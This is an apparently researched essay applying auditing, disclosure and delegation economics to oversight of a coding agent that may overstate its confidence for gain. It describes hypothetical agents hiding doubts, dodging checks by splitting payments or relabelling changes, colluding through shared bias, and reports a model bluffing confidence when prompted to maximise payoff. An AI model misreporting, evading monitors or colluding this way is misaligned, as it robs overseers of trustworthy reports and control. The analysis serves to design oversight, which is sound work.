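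However, checks that deter the agent find nothing, so the engineer will be tempted to stop doing them. If she decides afresh each time and a failure is as bad as fewer than 150 reviews, she never checks, because checking wouldn't be worth the effort even if the agent misreported all 12. If a failure is as bad as 300 reviews, the agent ends up misreporting about six of the 12, and she checks just often enough that it does equally well by misreporting or reporting honestly. Her losses are then equivalent to about 900 reviews per thousand decisions, compared with 62 if she could commit to the 50 checks. In Townsend's arrangement, a random device that both sides trust decides when an audit happens. The engineer could similarly let a program choose the cases and block each one until she has looked at it.

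### Checking where the stakes are higher

The same 50 checks deter more misreporting if she can choose where to use them. If she could recognise all 20 consequential changes, she could check every one, and the penalty would only have to match the gain. If she checked five of the 20 at random, the penalty would have to be four times the gain, but she would have 45 checks left for other work.

She does much better using an imperfect tool to choose some of the changes she checks than drawing them all at random. McKenzie and colleagues built a probe to detect high-stakes conversations. If it had the same error rates on code, it would flag about 18 of the 902 changes. She could check all of those and draw the other 32 from the rest. Since the probe catches 43% of high-stakes cases, a false report about a consequential change would then have a 45% chance of detection, and the penalty would need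 to be only 2.2 times the gain.

This assumes that the agent can't predict what the probe will flag. If it can, it will misreport only the changes that the probe misses. Each of those has a 3.6% chance of being in the random draw, so the penalty has to be 28 times the gain, which is more than she would need without the probe.

Relying on the agent's judgement of the stakes is even worse. Suppose she spends 40 checks on changes that the agent labels consequential and ten on the remaining 900 or so. If the agent labels its 12 doubtful changes routine, their chance of detection falls to 1.1%, and the penalty has to be 90 times the gain to deter misreporting. She therefore needs a measure of stakes that doesn't come from the agent, such as a list of the files and permissions that each change affects.

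### Lighter penalties for owning up

An agent that has already merged a doubtful change might still admit it, if admitting it costs less than staying silent. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, analyse this choice for people who have broken a rule. Someone who confesses pays a certain sanction r and escapes examination. Someone who says nothing faces examination with probability p and, if found out, a larger sanction s. They confess if

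r ≤ ps.

If the authority sets r equal to ps, the average penalty for breaking the rule stays the same, so deterrence doesn't change, but the authority no longer has to examine the people who confess. In the version with several kinds of violation, it most often examines people who report having done nothing wrong and never examines those who admit to the worst violations. An engineer who closely reviews the changes an agent escalates and ignores the rest does nearly the opposite.

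With a 5.5% chance of detection and a penalty of 18 times the gain, the expected penalty, ps, is about equal to the gain. An agent that confesses should therefore lose about what it gained by lying. If the engineer takes away all the agent's autonomy after it confesses, the agent does better to keep quiet. If she forgives it entirely, it can misreport whenever it likes and confess only when a check seems likely.

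Many people don't report themselves even under such schemes. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that the discount may be too small, or that people may not realise they have broken a rule or may know they are unusually unlikely to be caught. The last reason fits the selective agent well, since the agent can choose changes that look routine.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had a policy of this kind since 1995. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) describes how a facility that finds a violation through its own audit, discloses it promptly and corrects it can avoid the punitive part of the fine. The facility still has to pay back any money it saved by breaking the rule, so that nobody gains by violating on purpose and then confessing. A disclosure made after the EPA has announced an inspection doesn't count.

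Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) examined the cases filed under this policy from 1994 to 1999 and compared the violations that companies disclosed with those that regulators detected. According to Stafford, more than 90% of the disclosed violations concerned reporting and recordkeeping. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compared 551 companies that disclosed violations with a random sample of 551 that regulators had caught. It found a similar pattern, with disclosures more likely to be about reporting than about emissions or permits.

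This looks a lot like selective escalation, and Pfaff and Sanchirico speculate that some disclosures were "red herrings" to discourage inspections. But there are more innocent explanations. The policy excludes violations that cause serious harm. It also forgives only the punitive part of a fine, which favours disclosing violations that saved the company little money. Paperwork errors may also be cheaper for a company to find.

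Whatever the motive, disclosure reduced scrutiny of facilities. Stafford studied about 631,000 hazardous waste facilities, 325 of which had disclosed a violation in 2001, and found that disclosing lowered the probability of an inspection in 2002. Facilities with poor compliance records benefited most. An engineer who checks an agent less because it asks many sensible questions about error messages would give the same reward to an agent that is selective about which doubts it reports.

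The evidence that inspections prompt companies to disclose is mixed. Stafford found that frequently inspected facilities were more likely to disclose, while *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the policy. Company disclosures are also easier to check than the coding agent's reports, because an inspector can establish that a record is missing but not that an agent was really only 50% sure.

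### What could an AI system lose?

A penalty deters an agent only if it sets back the agent's own goals, which a fine paid by the company running it may not do. The most obvious penalty is to take away the agent's autonomy. In the 1,000-decision example, an honest agent merges 89% of its changes without review. If it gives each change 95% of the weight of the one before, it loses about 0.89 × 19 = 17 approvals when this freedom is permanently removed. That is just short of the 18-approval penalty that a random check of 50 cases requires. If avoiding review of a consequential change is worth five ordinary approvals to the agent, the required penalty rises to 90, far more than the agent would lose.

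Shutting down or retraining an agent may be a severe penalty if it has long-term goals, but not if it cares only about closing the current ticket. A severe penalty also gives the agent a stronger reason to hide the evidence, and if the agent expects the maximum penalty for its first lie, the penalty won't deter it from a second.

A developer can penalise misreporting more reliably in training, because training changes the model's behaviour whether or not the model cares about the penalty. She could audit one report in 18 and subtract 18 times the reward for each lie she finds. The average effect would be the same as auditing every report and subtracting the reward once per lie, but the rare, large penalties would make training noisier.

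But the model may learn only to avoid the lies that the audits catch. If the auditors never look at changes to access rights, for example, training gives it no reason to be honest about those.

### Why a confidence report is hard to audit

So far, checking a false report has always exposed it. Townsend makes the same assumption about audits, which reveal the firm's profit without error. But a review of a code change shows at best whether the change works, not whether the agent reported its confidence honestly. If a change that the agent rated 95% likely to work fails, the agent can say that one in 20 such changes should fail. And half of the changes that the selective agent misreports do work, so the engineer finds nothing wrong with them.

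Suppose she penalises the agent whenever a change it rated at 95% fails a check. Her 50 checks have only a 29% chance of including a misreported change that fails. She will also find two or three failures among the changes the agent rated honestly. Only half of the misreported changes fail, so the penalty has to double, to 36 times the gain, to deter misreporting.

An honest agent faces this penalty too. Its expected penalty for merging a sound routine change is a tenth of what it would gain by merging a consequential one without her review. If avoiding review of the routine change is worth less than the expected penalty, even an honest agent will escalate it, and she will be back to reviewing almost everything. Kaplow and Shavell point out that when audits make mistakes but the scheme otherwise works, the guilty confess, so everyone punished for a false report is innocent.

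Lovén and Tarkoma's model of scored reports includes a formal undetectability condition, which means that nothing the principal observes distinguishes an inflated report from an honest one by an agent with a better case. The engineer could form her own estimate by reading the change, but the agent may know things that she doesn't, so a difference between their estimates wouldn't prove that the agent lied.

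She can instead look at many outcomes together. If the agent reports r for n changes that really have a chance of r − d, she can expect nd fewer successes than it promised. Chance alone moves the number of successes by about √(n r(1 − r)). For the shortfall to reach two standard deviations, she needs

n = 4r(1 − r)/d².

The table applies this to fixes that the agent rates at 0.75, which is the approval threshold when a failure is as bad as four reviews. If a fix's real chance of working is d below the threshold, approving it is worse for her than reviewing it, on average by the equivalent of 4d reviews.

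| Overstatement (d) | Outcomes needed | Her extra loss by then, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 19 | 15 |
| 0.10 | 75 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 300 | 60 |
| 0.02 | 1,875 | 150 |
| 0.01 | 7,500 | 300 |

Halving the overstatement halves the harm from each fix but quadruples the number of outcomes she needs to detect it, so smaller exaggerations do more total damage before she notices them. These numbers are optimistic, since at two standard deviations she would miss the problem about half the time. To catch it nearly always, she would need more than four times as many outcomes, and if the developer updates the agent every month, she may have to start counting again after each update.

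She also can't tell from a shortfall why the reports were too high, since an honest but overconfident model would leave the same log. She could compare the agent's errors on changes where it gains from approval with its errors on changes where it doesn't. She would need enough outcomes of both kinds and some idea of the agent's goals.

### How banks reported their risks

Bank regulators have run this kind of statistical audit for decades. Large banks report a value-at-risk for their trading, which is a loss they are 99% confident they won't exceed on a given trading day. A bank must hold more capital when it reports a higher figure, so it can hold less by understating its risk.

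Regulators then count the exceptions, the days on which a bank lost more than its reported value-at-risk. A bank with four or fewer exceptions in the past year is in the green zone, one with five to nine is in the yellow zone, and one with ten or more is in the red zone. The capital requirement is a multiple of the reported value-at-risk, and the multiple rises from three to four as the number of exceptions increases.

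The test is rough. Over 250 trading days, an honest bank has about an 11% chance of five or more exceptions. A bank whose losses exceed the stated figure twice as often as it claims has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. The penalty is also modest. Even at the maximum multiple of four, a bank that understated its risk by a quarter would hold no more capital than an honest bank in the green zone, though it would face closer scrutiny and higher compliance costs.

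*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examined 497 quarterly records from 16 large commercial banks in the US, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. The banks averaged 0.09 exceptions a quarter from 2002 to 2006 and 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, while accurate reports would produce 0.63. Taken together, the reports look honest, because the average over the whole period was 0.54, slightly below the accurate rate.

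The researchers then compared each bank with its own record and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. The effect was stronger for banks with larger trading operations and when the financial system was under stress. The reports were therefore least reliable when banks had most to gain from understating their risk and regulators most needed accurate figures.

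To test whether the banks that were short of capital simply had worse risk models, Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of the line between the green and yellow zones. A bank that has just crossed the line already bears many of the extra costs, so it has less to lose from another exception. Banks just above the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it, and the quality of a risk model probably doesn't change that sharply between four exceptions and five. The sample of 16 banks is too small to be conclusive, but the result fits the theory well. It also suggests that a penalty can make those who have already incurred it harder to deter.

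The banks are closer to the coding agent's position than the companies that reported to the EPA. Like the agent, they repeatedly state a probability about their own performance, their stake in the answer varies, and the person overseeing them has to judge them from outcomes. But the regulator can see from a bank's accounts when its capital is low, and she gets a new outcome every trading day. The engineer can't look up how much the agent wants a particular approval, and she may wait months to learn whether a change was sound.

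### Asking for evidence instead of a number

The engineer could ask the agent to support its confidence with evidence she can verify, such as test results. In *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), a salesman has several pieces of information about a product. He can conceal any of them but can't falsify them. If the buyer can tell when he is withholding something, she assumes it is very bad, so his best response is to reveal everything.

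*Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) explains why sellers disclose their evidence, an argument Grossman also published in 1981. The seller with the best possible evidence shows it so that buyers don't mistake him for anyone worse. The seller with the second-best evidence is then the best of those who remain silent, so he shows his too, and so on down the scale.

This works only if the better sellers gain something by separating themselves from the rest, which isn't always true when the only decision is whether to review. The better coding agent's fixes have chances of working between 0.6 and 1. If it never shows evidence, the engineer expects an average chance of 0.8 and approves every fix, so the agent gains nothing by showing evidence for even its best ones. But if she treats missing evidence as a bad sign and reviews every fix that comes without it, the agent will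 show evidence whenever the chance is above 0.75. The fixes without evidence are then the ones she should review, and her average loss falls from 0.8 to 0.6875. Both outcomes are stable, so she benefits from insisting on evidence from the start.

Silence can also persist because the agent may have nothing to show. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, allowing for the possibility that they have none. An investor then can't tell a manager who knows nothing from one who is hiding bad news.

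Suppose that conclusive test results exist for only half of the better coding agent's fixes. The agent shows the good results and hides those that put a fix's chance of being correct below 0.75. The fixes it submits without results still have an average chance of about 0.77, so the engineer approves them all, including those with hidden bad results. She should review fixes submitted without results only if results exist for more than 64% of all fixes. She can raise that share above 64% by having a separate system test every change and keep the log, so that the agent can't plausibly say it has no results.

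An agent that chooses what to disclose may also choose worse work. In an example from Ben-Porath and colleagues, an agent cares only about how much an observer thinks its result is worth. It can choose a safe project worth 4, or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 6. The observer can't see the choice, and the agent has proof of the result only some of the time. If the observer expects the safe project, she assumes the result is 4 when the agent shows her nothing. The agent then does better to choose the risky project, show her a 6 if it can, and say nothing about a 0. If it has proof half the time, her estimate averages 4.5 instead of 4. But the observer anticipates this and lowers her expectations, and the agent still ends up choosing the risky project, which is worth 3 on average.

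For a coding agent, the risky project might be an ambitious rewrite instead of a small repair. A complete log would also remove the temptation to choose it, but wouldn't reveal a danger that nobody tests for.

### Second opinions

If several agents report on the same case, the principal can compare their reports without waiting for the outcome. In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2018) compared banks' risk estimates for loans that several banks had made jointly. Banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loan, especially if it was large, risky or hard for outsiders to assess. Differences between borrowers can't account for this gap, because the banks were rating the same borrower. The estimates from banks with less capital also explained less of the price of the loans, which suggests that those estimates contained less information.

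The comparison worked because the banks had different incentives. In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Krishna and Morgan extend the cheap-talk model with intervals to two fully informed experts who speak one after the other. If both experts want a higher decision than the principal does, she does no better by consulting both than by consulting only the less biased one. If one wants a higher decision than she does and the other wants a lower one, consulting both always helps.

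Comparing two agents' reports can fail to keep them honest if the agents share a bias. Suppose two coding agents both know that a fix has a 60% chance of working, but both want the freedom the engineer would give them if the chance were 72%. She asks them separately and believes the lower report. Honesty is stable, because if one agent says 60%, the other can't gain by saying 72%. But it is just as stable for both to say 72%, because neither can raise her estimate by claiming more, and either would get less freedom than it wants by claiming less. Both agents prefer this outcome, and two copies of the same model might reach it without communicating because they reason in the same way.

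A reviewer with the opposite bias would be more useful, for example an agent whose training rewarded it for finding faults. Ben-Porath and colleagues model such a reviewer as a challenger who wants the observer to think badly of the project and can disclose bad results. If only the challenger has access to evidence, the agent becomes too cautious, because the challenger will disclose any bad result and hide any good one. If the agent has better access than the challenger, it takes too much risk. The agent chooses the best project when both are equally likely to have the evidence. An engineer who sets one agent to check another should therefore give the checker the same logs and tools as the agent that wrote the change.

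## Should the principal set limits in advance instead of listening?

So far the principal has tried to make the agent's reports more believable with scores, audits, evidence and second opinions. She could instead decide in advance what the agent may do alone, and let it choose within those limits without reporting anything. Economists call this delegation. In the version that *On the Theory of Delegation* (Holmström, 1984) made standard, the principal picks a set of permitted decisions and the agent takes the one it likes best.

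### Letting the agent choose

In the cheap-talk model, the engineer wants the agent's freedom from checking to match the fix's chance of working, t, and the agent wants 0.12 more. All values of t from 0 to 1 are equally likely. If she decides after hearing the agent, she can hope for two credible words and an expected loss of about 0.035. If the agent sets its own freedom, it chooses t + 0.12 every time, and she loses 0.12² = 0.0144. (This lets the agent go above 1. If it can't, she loses about 0.013.)

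An agent that only gives advice has to be vague, because the principal would use a precise report to give it less freedom than it wants. If she lets the agent decide instead, it has no reason to garble what it knows, so she still loses from its bias but not from missing information. When she listens to an agent whose advice is limited to two possible words, her expected loss is b² + 1/48, where b is the bias. She would lose b² by letting the agent decide, and the extra 1/48 comes from hearing so little.

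*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that a principal prefers delegating the decision to listening as long as the conflict isn't too large relative to her own uncertainty. In this example, delegating is better than listening whenever the agent could say anything credible, and better than deciding without information until the agent's bias b reaches 0.289. If she already knows that every fix has a chance between 0.6 and 1, she loses only 0.0133 by deciding alone, so she shouldn't delegate to an agent with a bias of 0.12.

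### Where to put the cap

She can do better by capping the agent's freedom at some level c. The agent then gets what it wants up to t = c − b, and exactly c for every better fix. The cap makes a difference only for those better fixes, so she should set it at the freedom she would choose if she knew only that the fix was one of them. Their chances run from c − b to 1, which gives

c = (1 + c − b)/2, or c = 1 − b.

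At b = 0.12 the cap is 0.88, and it binds for fixes with a chance above 0.76. Below that point she loses b² each time. Above it, her decision is off by at most b in either direction. Her expected loss is

b²(1 − 2b) + 2b³/3 = b² − 4b³/3,

which is about 0.012. The same cap of 0.88 also rescues delegation when all chances lie between 0.6 and 1, where it brings her loss down to 0.009.

| Bias b | Best cheap talk | Agent decides freely | Agent decides up to 1 − b |
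|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.013 | 0.0016 | 0.0015 |
| 0.12 | 0.035 | 0.0144 | 0.0121 |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |
| 0.40 | 0.083 | 0.1600 | 0.0747 |
| 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

Banning some decisions below the cap wouldn't help. If she banned every level of freedom between 0.4 and 0.6, an agent that wanted 0.45 would take 0.4 and one that wanted 0.55 would take 0.6. These shifts cancel out on average, so the ban leaves the bias unchanged and adds noise. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) proves that no other rule beats the cap in this model, even one that uses chance.

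The proof relies on all chances being equally likely. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example with only two kinds of case. The agent has a bias of 0.1, so it wants 0.5 when the principal wants 0.4, and 1 when she wants 0.9. If she permits only 0.4 and 0.9, the agent picks the one she wants each time. No cap can do this, because a cap high enough for the second case lets the agent take 0.5 in the first. An engineer whose agent does two clearly different kinds of work might therefore offer it two fixed levels of freedom with nothing in between.

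A gap in the permitted decisions can also be useful when the agent has to work to find out how good its fix is. In *Benefiting from Bias*, Ball and Gao (2023) find that when the bias is small, the principal should ban the decisions around the one the agent would choose if it knew nothing. The ban makes staying uninformed worse for the agent, so it investigates more. For example, a coding agent could be allowed to merge a fix or hand it over for a full review, but not to ask for a quick skim, which it would otherwise choose when it hasn't run the tests.

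### Keeping to the limit

The cap works only if the engineer lets the agent choose freely below it. If she uses its choices to judge how good each fix is and then restricts its freedom accordingly, those choices become reports again, and the two of them can again communicate with only two words. Dessein finds that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

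She will also be tempted to raise the cap when a fix has a 95% chance of working, because both she and the agent then want more than 0.88. But if she waives the cap on request, the agent will ask for a waiver whenever the chance is above 76%. Building the cap into the software's permissions would help her resist both temptations.

When the only choice is between merging and escalating, the principal gains nothing by delegating the decision to the agent. The agent merges everything above its own threshold, just as it would if she believed its "act" messages. If she would do better ignoring those messages, she shouldn't delegate either. In that case, a useful limit has to depend on something besides the agent's opinion of the fix.

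### When the agent should not decide

Once the bias reaches 0.5, the best cap is 0.5 and the agent always chooses it, so the engineer is in effect deciding alone. A smaller average bias can be just as bad if the conflict is concentrated in the cases that matter. Suppose the agent wants exactly what she wants in 98% of cases, but wants complete freedom in the other 2%, where any error counts 100 times as much. Her expected loss is 0.67 if she lets the agent decide everything, but only 0.25 if she ignores it and always chooses 0.5.

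If the principal can recognise the 2% and keep those decisions for herself, her loss falls to 0.17. Otherwise, she can impose a single cap of about 0.55 on everything, for a loss of 0.20. Under that cap, the agent can still ask for closer checking of weak routine fixes, which helps her without requiring her to trust it about anything else.

Squared losses also treat too much freedom and too little as equally harmful, which is wrong for an action that nobody can undo. Suppose that too much freedom is k times as costly as too little. The reasoning behind the cap then gives

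c = 1 − b√k.

With k = 20 and a bias of 0.12, the cap drops from 0.88 to 0.46. Delegation has value only if the bias b is below 1/(1 + √k). That limit is 0.5 when k = 1, 0.09 when k = 100 and 0.03 when k = 1,000, so for irreversible actions even a slight bias is enough reason for the principal to keep the decision.

The engineer may also have no idea which cases will come up. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, look for the rule with the smallest expected loss in its worst case. If the rule can't use chance, the principal can do no better than letting the agent decide everything when b is at most 0.5, and nothing when b is larger. Their best rule, which does use chance, always permits one low default decision, bans the range just above it, and permits a higher range with random limits. The ban keeps an agent with a weak case at the default, because the next permitted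 decision is further from what the agent wants.

At b = 0.5, this rule cuts the worst-case loss by a third, from 0.25 to 0.17. At b = 0.12, the reduction is less than 0.1%, so an engineer with a mildly biased agent has little reason to use it. The rule remains optimal when the principal knows only an upper limit on the bias, which is probably the most that anyone could establish about a real coding agent.

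### Rules based on what the principal can see

Companies already set many limits that don't depend on anyone's confidence. For example, an employee may need a signature to spend more than a certain amount. The engineer could similarly review every change that puts more than a certain sum at risk, that she can't roll back, or that gives somebody new access. The agent then has no reason to overstate its confidence in these changes, because she reviews them whatever it reports.

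In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, the selective agent hides its doubts about 12 of the 20 consequential changes. Suppose the principal's rule catches 18 of those 20 and also flags 60 routine changes, six of which the agent would have escalated anyway. The rule adds 72 reviews and prevents an expected 5.4 failures, so it is worthwhile if a consequential failure is worse than about 13 reviews. Reviewing everything the agent did not escalate would be worthwhile only if a consequential failure were worse than about 150 reviews.

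The rule can still be worthwhile even though about 61 of the 72 extra reviews are of sound changes. If a failure is as bad as W = 1,000 reviews and one in 500 changes in a category would fail, she should review the whole category, even though she will find nothing wrong 499 times out of 500. The practical danger is that she stops looking closely after the first hundred reviews.

Setting limits in advance gives the agent a new reason to make consequential changes look routine, which it can do without misstating its confidence. If the principal reviews payments above $5,000, the agent can send $12,000 in three parts. If she reviews changes to permissions, it can have an existing script make the change, or describe the work as a cleanup.

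She can make this harder by measuring effects instead of labels. Using records that the agent can't edit, she could add up all the payments to each supplier over a month, or compare everybody's access before and after each change. But forty honest payments of $150 to one supplier would also cross the $5,000 line, and the agent could respond by spreading its payments over several suppliers. She could also change the feature itself. A backup or a day's delay before a deletion takes effect makes the deletion reversible, so she needs to review less.

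Ambrus and Egorov (2009), in *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives*, study a principal who can attach burdensome paperwork to certain actions. They find that the best contract can include paperwork even when it is pure waste. Paperwork deters people because it takes time. But a language model can fill in a ten-page form in seconds, so the form would deter it only if the effort counted against one of its goals.

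### A quota on unreviewed actions

The engineer could also limit how many fixes the agent merges alone and let it choose which ones. Suppose the weaker agent's fixes have chances of working that are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The agent shares her loss when a merged fix fails, but it gains so much from each merge that it would merge everything if allowed. She tells it to merge exactly a quarter of its fixes. Its total gain from merging is then the same whichever fixes it picks, so its choice affects only how many of them fail. Both of them are better off with fewer failures, so the agent merges the quarter most likely to work.

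This helps even with small batches. Her loss is 1 per fix if she reviews every fix, and it would be 0.875 if the reports were honest.

| Fixes in the batch | Merges allowed | Her expected loss per fix |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.950 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.917 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.893 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 0.875 |

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, proved a general result of this kind. In one of their examples, two people vote on a series of questions and care either mildly or strongly about each. Both claim to care strongly when asked about a single question, but they have a reason to answer truthfully when asked which of two questions they care about more. When there are many questions, a quota lets each person claim each strength of feeling only as often as it is expected to occur, and the best strategy is to be as truthful as the quota allows.

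The quota forces some false claims because the real frequencies vary. In a batch of 1,000 fixes, the number with a chance above 0.75 will typically differ from 250 by about 14. The share of forced false claims shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of decisions. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects a bound in that article, but the share still falls to zero as the number of decisions grows.

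To set the quota, the engineer has to know how often good fixes occur. If an update makes the agent worse, so that its fixes' chances of working range only from 0 to 0.8, the best quarter will fail 30% of the time. Her loss per fix is then 1.05, which is more than if she had reviewed everything. The quota also doesn't help her if the agent gains from merging but doesn't care at all whether a fix works, since it has no reason to prefer the good ones.

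### Spending the quota on the cases that matter

A quota removes the effect of the agent's gain from merging only if that gain is the same for every fix. Suppose the agent gains five times as much from merging a consequential change as a routine one. Over the 1,000 decisions, an honest agent would merge 890 changes without escalating them, so the engineer sets the quota at 890. The selective agent merges all 20 consequential changes, including the 12 doubtful ones. To stay within the quota, it escalates 12 sound routine changes that it would otherwise have merged.

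The principal still expects six consequential failures. The quota has also removed one of the few signs of trouble, because the agent now escalates 11.0% of its cases, the same share as an honest agent.

Jackson and Sonnenschein's theorem doesn't cover this situation. In their model, each person's payoff from an outcome depends only on that person's own private information, so if somebody swaps two claims, everyone else expects to do as well as before. The rule is already efficient, so nobody can gain from a swap that leaves the others no worse off. But the engineer's payoff depends on what the agent knows about each change, so the agent can gain from a swap at her expense.

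Linking decisions can still be powerful when the agent's bias is the same on every decision. According to *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022), a principal can benefit somewhat from delegating two decisions together even when the bias is too large for her to delegate either one separately. She lets the agent go further on one if it holds back on the other. In *Aligned Delegation*, Frankel (2014) considers a principal who is unsure what her agent wants, and finds rankings, quotas and budgets that make every type of agent in the model behave as if it shared her preferences. This result depends heavily on which types the model allows, as the example of the selective agent shows.

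A budget weighted by stakes would deal with the selective agent better than a plain count. *Delegating Multiple Decisions* (Frankel, 2016) finds that ceilings on the weighted average of decisions come close to the principal's ideal when the decisions are numerous and independent. If merging a database migration used up as much of the budget as 50 routine merges, an agent that valued it at five routine merges would rather escalate it. But the engineer has to recognise a migration to give it that weight, so a weighted budget has the same weakness as a rule based on features. If she can recognise consequential changes, reviewing all 20 may be simpler, unless each review takes days.

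### When both alignment and ability are in doubt

In practice the principal will be unsure of the agent's goals and competence. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) treats delegation under this uncertainty as a bet. The principal weighs how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how close its values are to hers, and which options and problems it has access to (its reach), without knowing any of these for certain.

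A principal who is willing to delegate every possible decision to an agent must meet severe requirements. Even if they share values, she must have what philosophers call total trust, which means that whenever she learns the agent expects some quantity to be at least x, she expects at least x too. If their values may differ, she must also come to agree with the agent's ranking of any two acts once she learns what it believes and wants. Herrmann and colleagues prove this for agents that maximise expected utility, which language models may not do.

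The requirements are much weaker for a limited kind of decision. In one of their examples, the principal thinks rain is as likely as not. The agent is badly underconfident: it says 60% when rain is certain and 40% when dry weather is certain. Yet whatever the odds, she never does worse by letting it decide whether to take a simple bet on rain than by deciding on her own, and with even odds she does better. If she could count on the agent to report honestly, she would do better still by listening, since she would know that "60%" meant rain was certain.

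For decisions that arise repeatedly, Herrmann and colleagues add up the expected losses from the agent's mistakes, subtract the gains from its correct choices, and compare the result with the same total for the principal. The same agent can pass this test for one kind of work and fail it for another. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 90% chance that her agent is honest and a 10% chance that it is selective. The agent's type makes no difference for the 980 routine changes, because both types escalate the same 98. For the 20 consequential changes, her loss is 20 if she reviews them all. If she lets the agent decide, her loss is 12 with an honest agent and 6W with a selective one, or 10.8 + 0.6W on average. She should therefore delegate the consequential changes only if W is below about 15.

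Even an honest agent can be wrong about which changes are safe. If each of the eight changes it considers safe has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, letting it decide costs 12 + 0.08W. That is less than the 20 it costs to review every change only if W is below 100. If W is higher, the principal should review all 20 changes even if she has no doubts about the agent's goals.

She could try to find out by delegating for a while and watching the results. Early simulations by Herrmann and colleagues suggest that this works when the same kinds of problem keep coming up, but the researchers warn that it works less well as the stakes rise. With W = 1,000, a single failure during the trial would be as bad for her as 50 rounds of reviewing all 20 changes.

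The engineer can control the agent's reach more easily than the other factors. Herrmann and colleagues point out that delegating can make sense even when the agent tries to do as badly as possible for the principal, if its worst option is better for her than her own best one. They have in mind agents with access to better opportunities, but the engineer can also improve an agent's worst option by removing the dangerous ones. An agent that works on a copy of the customer database, and cannot send data out or change the original, can do little damage whatever it wants and however sure it claims to be.

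## Do current language models misreport their confidence for gain?

Caps, quotas and restricted access all have drawbacks for the engineer. Which of them she needs depends partly on whether her agent misjudges its chances or misreports them for gain, and she can't determine that from her log alone.

An experiment can distinguish strategic overstatement from error or habit if it keeps what the agent knows fixed and changes only what the report earns. Suppose an agent wants an engineer to approve a fix and says it is 80% likely to work, but only 60% of such fixes do. The engineer then asks about the same fix in a setting where the answer won't affect any decision. If the agent still says 80%, it is mistaken or overstates out of habit. If it says 60%, it knew the lower figure and added 20 points because of the chance of approval.

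### A model playing the Confidence Game

Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B, the model that Turtel's group trained on scoring rules, play the agent in their two-round game. They told the model its true chance of success, 85% on an easy task and 15% on a hard one, so it didn't have to estimate this itself. It could report only 85% or 15%, and it earned a fee if the user delegated. Across almost 4,000 reports, the researchers varied how honest and able the user believed the agent to be, and how much the first fee mattered compared with the second.

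The model claimed 85% confidence on 56% of the hard tasks but claimed 15% on fewer than 2% of the easy ones. Careless reading would produce mistakes in both directions, so the fee is the more likely explanation.

However, the prompt called the model strategic, told it that such an agent's report need not match the truth, and instructed it to maximise its payoff. The 56% therefore shows how the model behaves when given a motive, not that it already had one. This is still a practical problem, because a company could put a similar instruction in a prompt that its customers never see.

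How often the model bluffed was only loosely related to what it could gain. In nine of the 25 combinations of beliefs, the user trusts the agent so little that a perfect strategist could not gain from any report. The model still bluffed on 47% of hard tasks in those nine, compared with 61% in the other 16. This comparison is imperfect because the model bluffed less than a perfect strategist would. A user who knew how it actually reported would still have delegated after a high report in half of those low-trust cases, so bluffing could sometimes earn a fee.

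The weight on the first fee had a clearer effect. When one failure could cost the agent the user's trust, the agent bluffed 53% to 59% of the time at the three lower weights and 69% of the time at the highest. Theory predicts a jump at the highest weight. But the bluffing rate also jumped, from 58% to 75%, when the agent's reputation would have survived a failure, although a perfect strategist would have bluffed every time in that case.

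The model's forecasts suggest why it did not bluff more often. Before each choice, it stated the payoff it expected from each report. When a high report was certain to lead to delegation, it put the chance of delegation at 68% on average, and when the next fee was safe, it expected less than half of that fee. It picked the report with the higher stated payoff 95% of the time when the two payoffs differed. A model that predicted the user better might therefore bluff more.

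The bluffing rate also depended on the wording of the prompt, ranging from 56% to 86% of hard tasks across the five versions compared. It was 83% when the researchers asked only for a report, and 62% when they pointed out that the report would also affect the next round and told the model to work out both effects. The 56% figure comes from the version that asked for all the expected payoffs.

### The same questions with and without a fee

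The researchers then gave the model real multiple-choice mathematics questions and let it estimate its own chances. They asked each question once plainly and once inside the game, where the model could report any confidence from 0 to 1. The table covers 1,088 such pairs.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share of answers that were right | 0.726 | 0.665 |
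| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence when right, minus average when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy of answers rated 0.90 or higher | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The gap between stated confidence and accuracy doubled, but nearly two thirds of the increase came from additional wrong answers, and stated confidence rose by less than four points. The experiment didn't fully hold the model's performance fixed, so the doubling overstates how much the model inflated its reports. Arghal's group tried a shorter game prompt, a higher limit on output length, and a version without the instruction to reason. Accuracy fell by about the same amount each time, and they don't know why.

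The fourth row of the table is stronger evidence of strategic reporting. The model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only half as well in the game as outside it, and 56% of its reports in the game were exactly 1. When it had rated a question below 0.6 outside the game, it reported at least 0.6 in the game 65% of the time. Part of that could be chance, because the model's ratings vary between attempts and these questions were chosen for their low first ratings.

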